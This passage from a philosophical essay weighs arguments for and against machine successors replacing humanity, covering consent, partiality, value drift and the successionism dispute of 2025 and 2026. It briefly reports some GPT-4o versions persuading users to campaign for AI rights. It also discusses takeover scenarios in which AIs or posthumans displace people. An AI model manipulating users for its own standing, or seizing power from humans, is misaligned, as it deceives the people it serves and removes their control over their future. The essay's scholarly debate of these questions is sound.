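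In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples without a special bias, by counting a thing's history as part of its value. Humanity's long past would then count in its favour, but a large enough gain could still outweigh it. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) prefers an explanation he calls object-affecting, on which what matters is how our choice affects the valuable thing itself. Destroying humanity would then be a loss to something that exists, whereas not building its successors would be a loss to nothing. This explanation would help humanity's case more, but it has trouble with Shiller's coal example, in which a choice seems wrong although no particular person is worse off.

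### Other people's better children

A parent offered a happier, cleverer and kinder child in exchange for their own would refuse, and this wouldn't seem like a mistake, because parents love their particular child and not whichever child has the best qualities. Humans might be attached to humanity in the same way, even if machine successors had better qualities.

The comparison works well for people who are already alive, but less well for those who might live a thousand years from now, because nobody yet knows or loves them. A couple planning a baby, for example, can hope for a healthy one without betraying anybody. The comparison also gives little support to Moravec, who called machines our children. If they are, they are our younger children, and parents don't usually dispossess an older child to provide for a younger one.

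In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler offered a reason to care about people who don't yet exist. He asked readers to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. In another version, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but humanity has become infertile. Scheffler expected people in either situation to lose heart. A researcher would see little point in starting work on a cancer treatment forty years away, and many people would feel the same about writing books or repairing old buildings. He concluded that much of the value of what we do now depends on others coming after us, in some ways more than on our own survival.

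Machine successors could fill part of this gap. They might be as interested in a mathematician's theorems as people would be. But the cancer treatment would be no use to them, and someone who hoped to hand on a religion might not accept them as believers. So Scheffler's argument favours heirs who would carry on what we care about, and humans would usually be better at that.

In *A good exit*, Handfield asks what reasons there are to delay the end of our species, given that it will come some day. He argues that the main ones come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour delay, but he expects them eventually to favour a faster end, which would leave our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons. If Handfield is right, someone can have good reasons to refuse Shiller's invitation that don't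 depend on finding a mistake in his calculations.

### Partiality and rights

Loyalty to humanity is a much better reason for not creating machine successors than for mistreating them afterwards. Loyalty lets people favour their own, but it doesn't let them do whatever they like to others. A parent may pay for her daughter's education and not a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's savings to do it. Similarly, humans could decline to build successors without wronging anyone, because a being that never exists has no complaint. But once they had built machines that could feel, they would have no right to torture them or delete them for convenience.

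Rights also protect humans against successors, as in Alexander's example of the alien fleet. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Likewise, someone certain that machines lived better lives would still have to justify killing people or taking what they need to live.

Shiller avoids this difficulty by proposing a gradual, voluntary end. Truthdig's *The Bright Side of Extinction* distinguishes the process of going extinct from other aspects of extinction. Almost everyone can agree that a massacre is a terrible process, but a slow decline in which everybody lived comfortably and had as many children as they wanted might violate nobody's rights. Anyone who objected to such a decline would have to object to the resulting world without humans, for the sort of reasons Cohen and Scheffler give.

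Voluntary extinction would take about a thousand years if every couple had one child, because the population would halve each generation and 8.2 billion people would take about 33 generations to dwindle to one. Nearly everybody would also have to take part. If 99 per cent of people had no children, but the rest had four per couple and their descendants did the same, those 82 million people would double in number each generation and exceed 10 billion after seven generations. Selection works against voluntary extinction, because the people who decline to take part are the ones who leave descendants. Complete extinction would probably require putting pressure on them, such as laws or very high rents, and would then no longer be clearly voluntary.

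### Who could consent?

People can agree to risk their own lives, but it is much harder to see who could agree on behalf of humanity. If 99.9 per cent of people voted to hand the Earth to machines, about 8 million would have refused, and the majority would have no right to give up those people's lives, even though it may set their taxes.

Jan Kulveit goes further in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He argues that people alive today have no right to make such a decision for all potential future humans, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to get us here. The appeal to ancestors is weak, because many of them also wanted us to keep their monarchies and religions, and we don't feel bound by that. The appeal to future people is stronger, but it makes permanent subordination to machines harder to justify than a childless end. If humanity stopped having children, nobody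 would be born who could object, whereas if it handed power to machines permanently and went on having children, all those children would live under an arrangement they had never accepted and couldn't undo.

Consent also requires an alternative. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, benevolent if all went well, to rule humanity for ever. He told her that he would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought superintelligence was unstoppable and couldn't see where else it would lead. He was helping to build it, but he had given up rather than consented. Teslo objects that even such hopeful visions leave little room for people to determine their own lives. Torres quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, making a similar point. Altman said that if he weren't involved, he would ask why the people who were should get to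 decide what happened to him.

### What the public and researchers think

In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI, either altogether or until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5 per cent wanted fast, unregulated development. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 69 per cent of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI, while 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. Someone can consistently hold both views, opposing the creation of sentient AI but wanting it treated properly if somebody else creates it.

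The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in 2019 to compare three futures: one with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe killed 80 per cent of humanity, and one in which it killed everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80 per cent. Nearly half did when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. Much of people's horror at extinction therefore seems to be about the deaths, and the absence of humanity matters more to them when nobody has to die.

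Surveys of AI researchers have mostly collected predictions rather than views on what ought to happen. In the largest, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median respondent gave about a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of AI would be, but it gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" result, so a researcher who would have welcomed extinction had no natural way to say so.

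None of these surveys included a question about whether it would be acceptable for happier machines to replace us. The public's answer would matter for consent, since a small group of builders can't claim to speak for humanity if the public disagrees with them, but it wouldn't settle who was right about the value of machines.

### Descendants who drift

Hanson challenges everyone who wants to keep the future human. Values have changed enormously in the past thousand years and will keep changing. If each generation kept 95 per cent of the previous one's values, only a tenth would remain after 45 generations, or about 1,350 years. Hanson asks why we should be horrified by machines that share a tenth of our values now if we accept descendants like that because they are human. He suspects that people are simply favouring their own DNA.

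Part of the answer is that slow change leaves people time to object. Children argue with their parents, and societies sometimes take up old values again. Shared hunger, illness and dependence on others also limit how far human values are likely to drift, at least while bodies stay much the same. And customs can change over a thousand years without anyone alive today losing anything, whereas a sudden takeover would happen to living people. But these are reasons to prefer gradual change, which could also end with machines replacing humans. Someone who feels no closer to the humans of the year 12,000 than to an AI can accept Hanson's conclusion without much distress.

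Carlsmith gave a fuller reply in a series of essays, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He begins with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaska's grizzly bears, loved them, and was killed and eaten by one. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness and doesn't want us to treat AIs as enemies just because they are strange, but he thinks they can still be dangerous. In his view, we should worry that an AI might kill people and take what belongs to them, as we would worry about a human who was likely to do that.

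Carlsmith accepts that Hanson's challenge has some force against people who expect any small difference in values to ruin the future. By that standard, they should fear giving power to almost any other human. He suggests avoiding giving one set of values control of everything. He recommends the habits that already let people who disagree live together, such as tolerance, respect for boundaries and a willingness to share. We can also influence our descendants without tyrannising them, by giving them reasons as a teacher does instead of brainwashing them.

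This is the best reply to Hanson because it tests conduct instead of kinship, so a peaceful machine could pass where a murderous grandchild would fail. It gives less protection against machines that respect every boundary but still outbid us for land. Carlsmith took up that problem the following year in his talk on whether goodness can compete.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Kulveit mainly explains why successionism spreads, and he deliberately sets aside whether it is true. People who build AI know that it may be dangerous, yet they want to think of themselves as heroes. They may also grieve at becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear ending up on the wrong side of history, and believe from long experience that technology makes life better. The idea that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all these tensions. Kulveit thinks it draws on views that are already popular, including contempt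 for humanity, opposition to speciesism, belief in inevitable progress and admiration for strength. Chatbots can spread it too, since those that claim to be conscious may win attention and protection from their users.

Successionism could be correct even if all this is true. If researchers would come to believe it equally often whether it was true or false, their belief is no evidence either way, and we have to look at their arguments. A similar explanation could apply to people who fear AI, some of whom may enjoy knowing a terrible secret.

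Kulveit does address the reasons for successionism directly in an appendix, and his arguments there would be just as good if every successionist had pure motives. The most important is that successionists defend a modest claim, that some kind of succession might one day be good, and then treat it as support for whatever succession will happen if nobody prevents it. He adds that an AI can get better at persuading people without getting wiser. Some versions of GPT-4o convinced users to campaign for AI rights, but few people would want GPT-4o to run the future.

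Sigal Samuel, who reported on Faggella's symposium for Vox, wants a new humanism to compete with successionism. She argues that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us", a view close to Williams's. But she thinks it's a mistake to defend humans as they are now, because farming has changed our jaws and algorithms are changing our attention. She thinks humanists should ask which changes we want. If her argument is right, humans can refuse to be replaced because they are valuable to themselves, though conscious machines would be valuable to themselves in the same way. She also warns that several of successionism's wealthy supporters want to escape democratic control. That is a good reason to watch how they use their power, but it doesn't affect whether machines would be good successors.

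Samuel finds Pope Leo XIV's response insufficient. Leo wrote of "the pressing duty to remain profoundly human" in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). The Catholic Church teaches that God made every person in his image, so its defence of humanity rests on a universe in which somebody is on our side, which Williams thought we had to do without. This teaching gives believers a real reason, and it protects babies and people with dementia as fully as anyone else, but it has little force for those who don't believe it.

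The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström has also criticised those who welcome the end of humanity. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that articles like his and Samuel's draw attention to only one form of the danger. Many people in Silicon Valley reject the idea of a separate AI species but hope to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Altman, for instance, has said that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading. Torres regards the hope of becoming posthuman as pro-extinction too. Some who share it say that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans, but Torres thinks that such powerful beings would have no reason to keep us once we were useless and in their way.

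It is unfair to say that people want an outcome merely because their plans might lead to it. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, another of the article's examples, would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Torres also treats it as obvious that the plans would lead to extinction, when that depends on the questions about property, law and competition that have divided everyone else. But a person driven off their land by an upload has lost just as much as one driven off by an AI, so Torres is right to worry about both.
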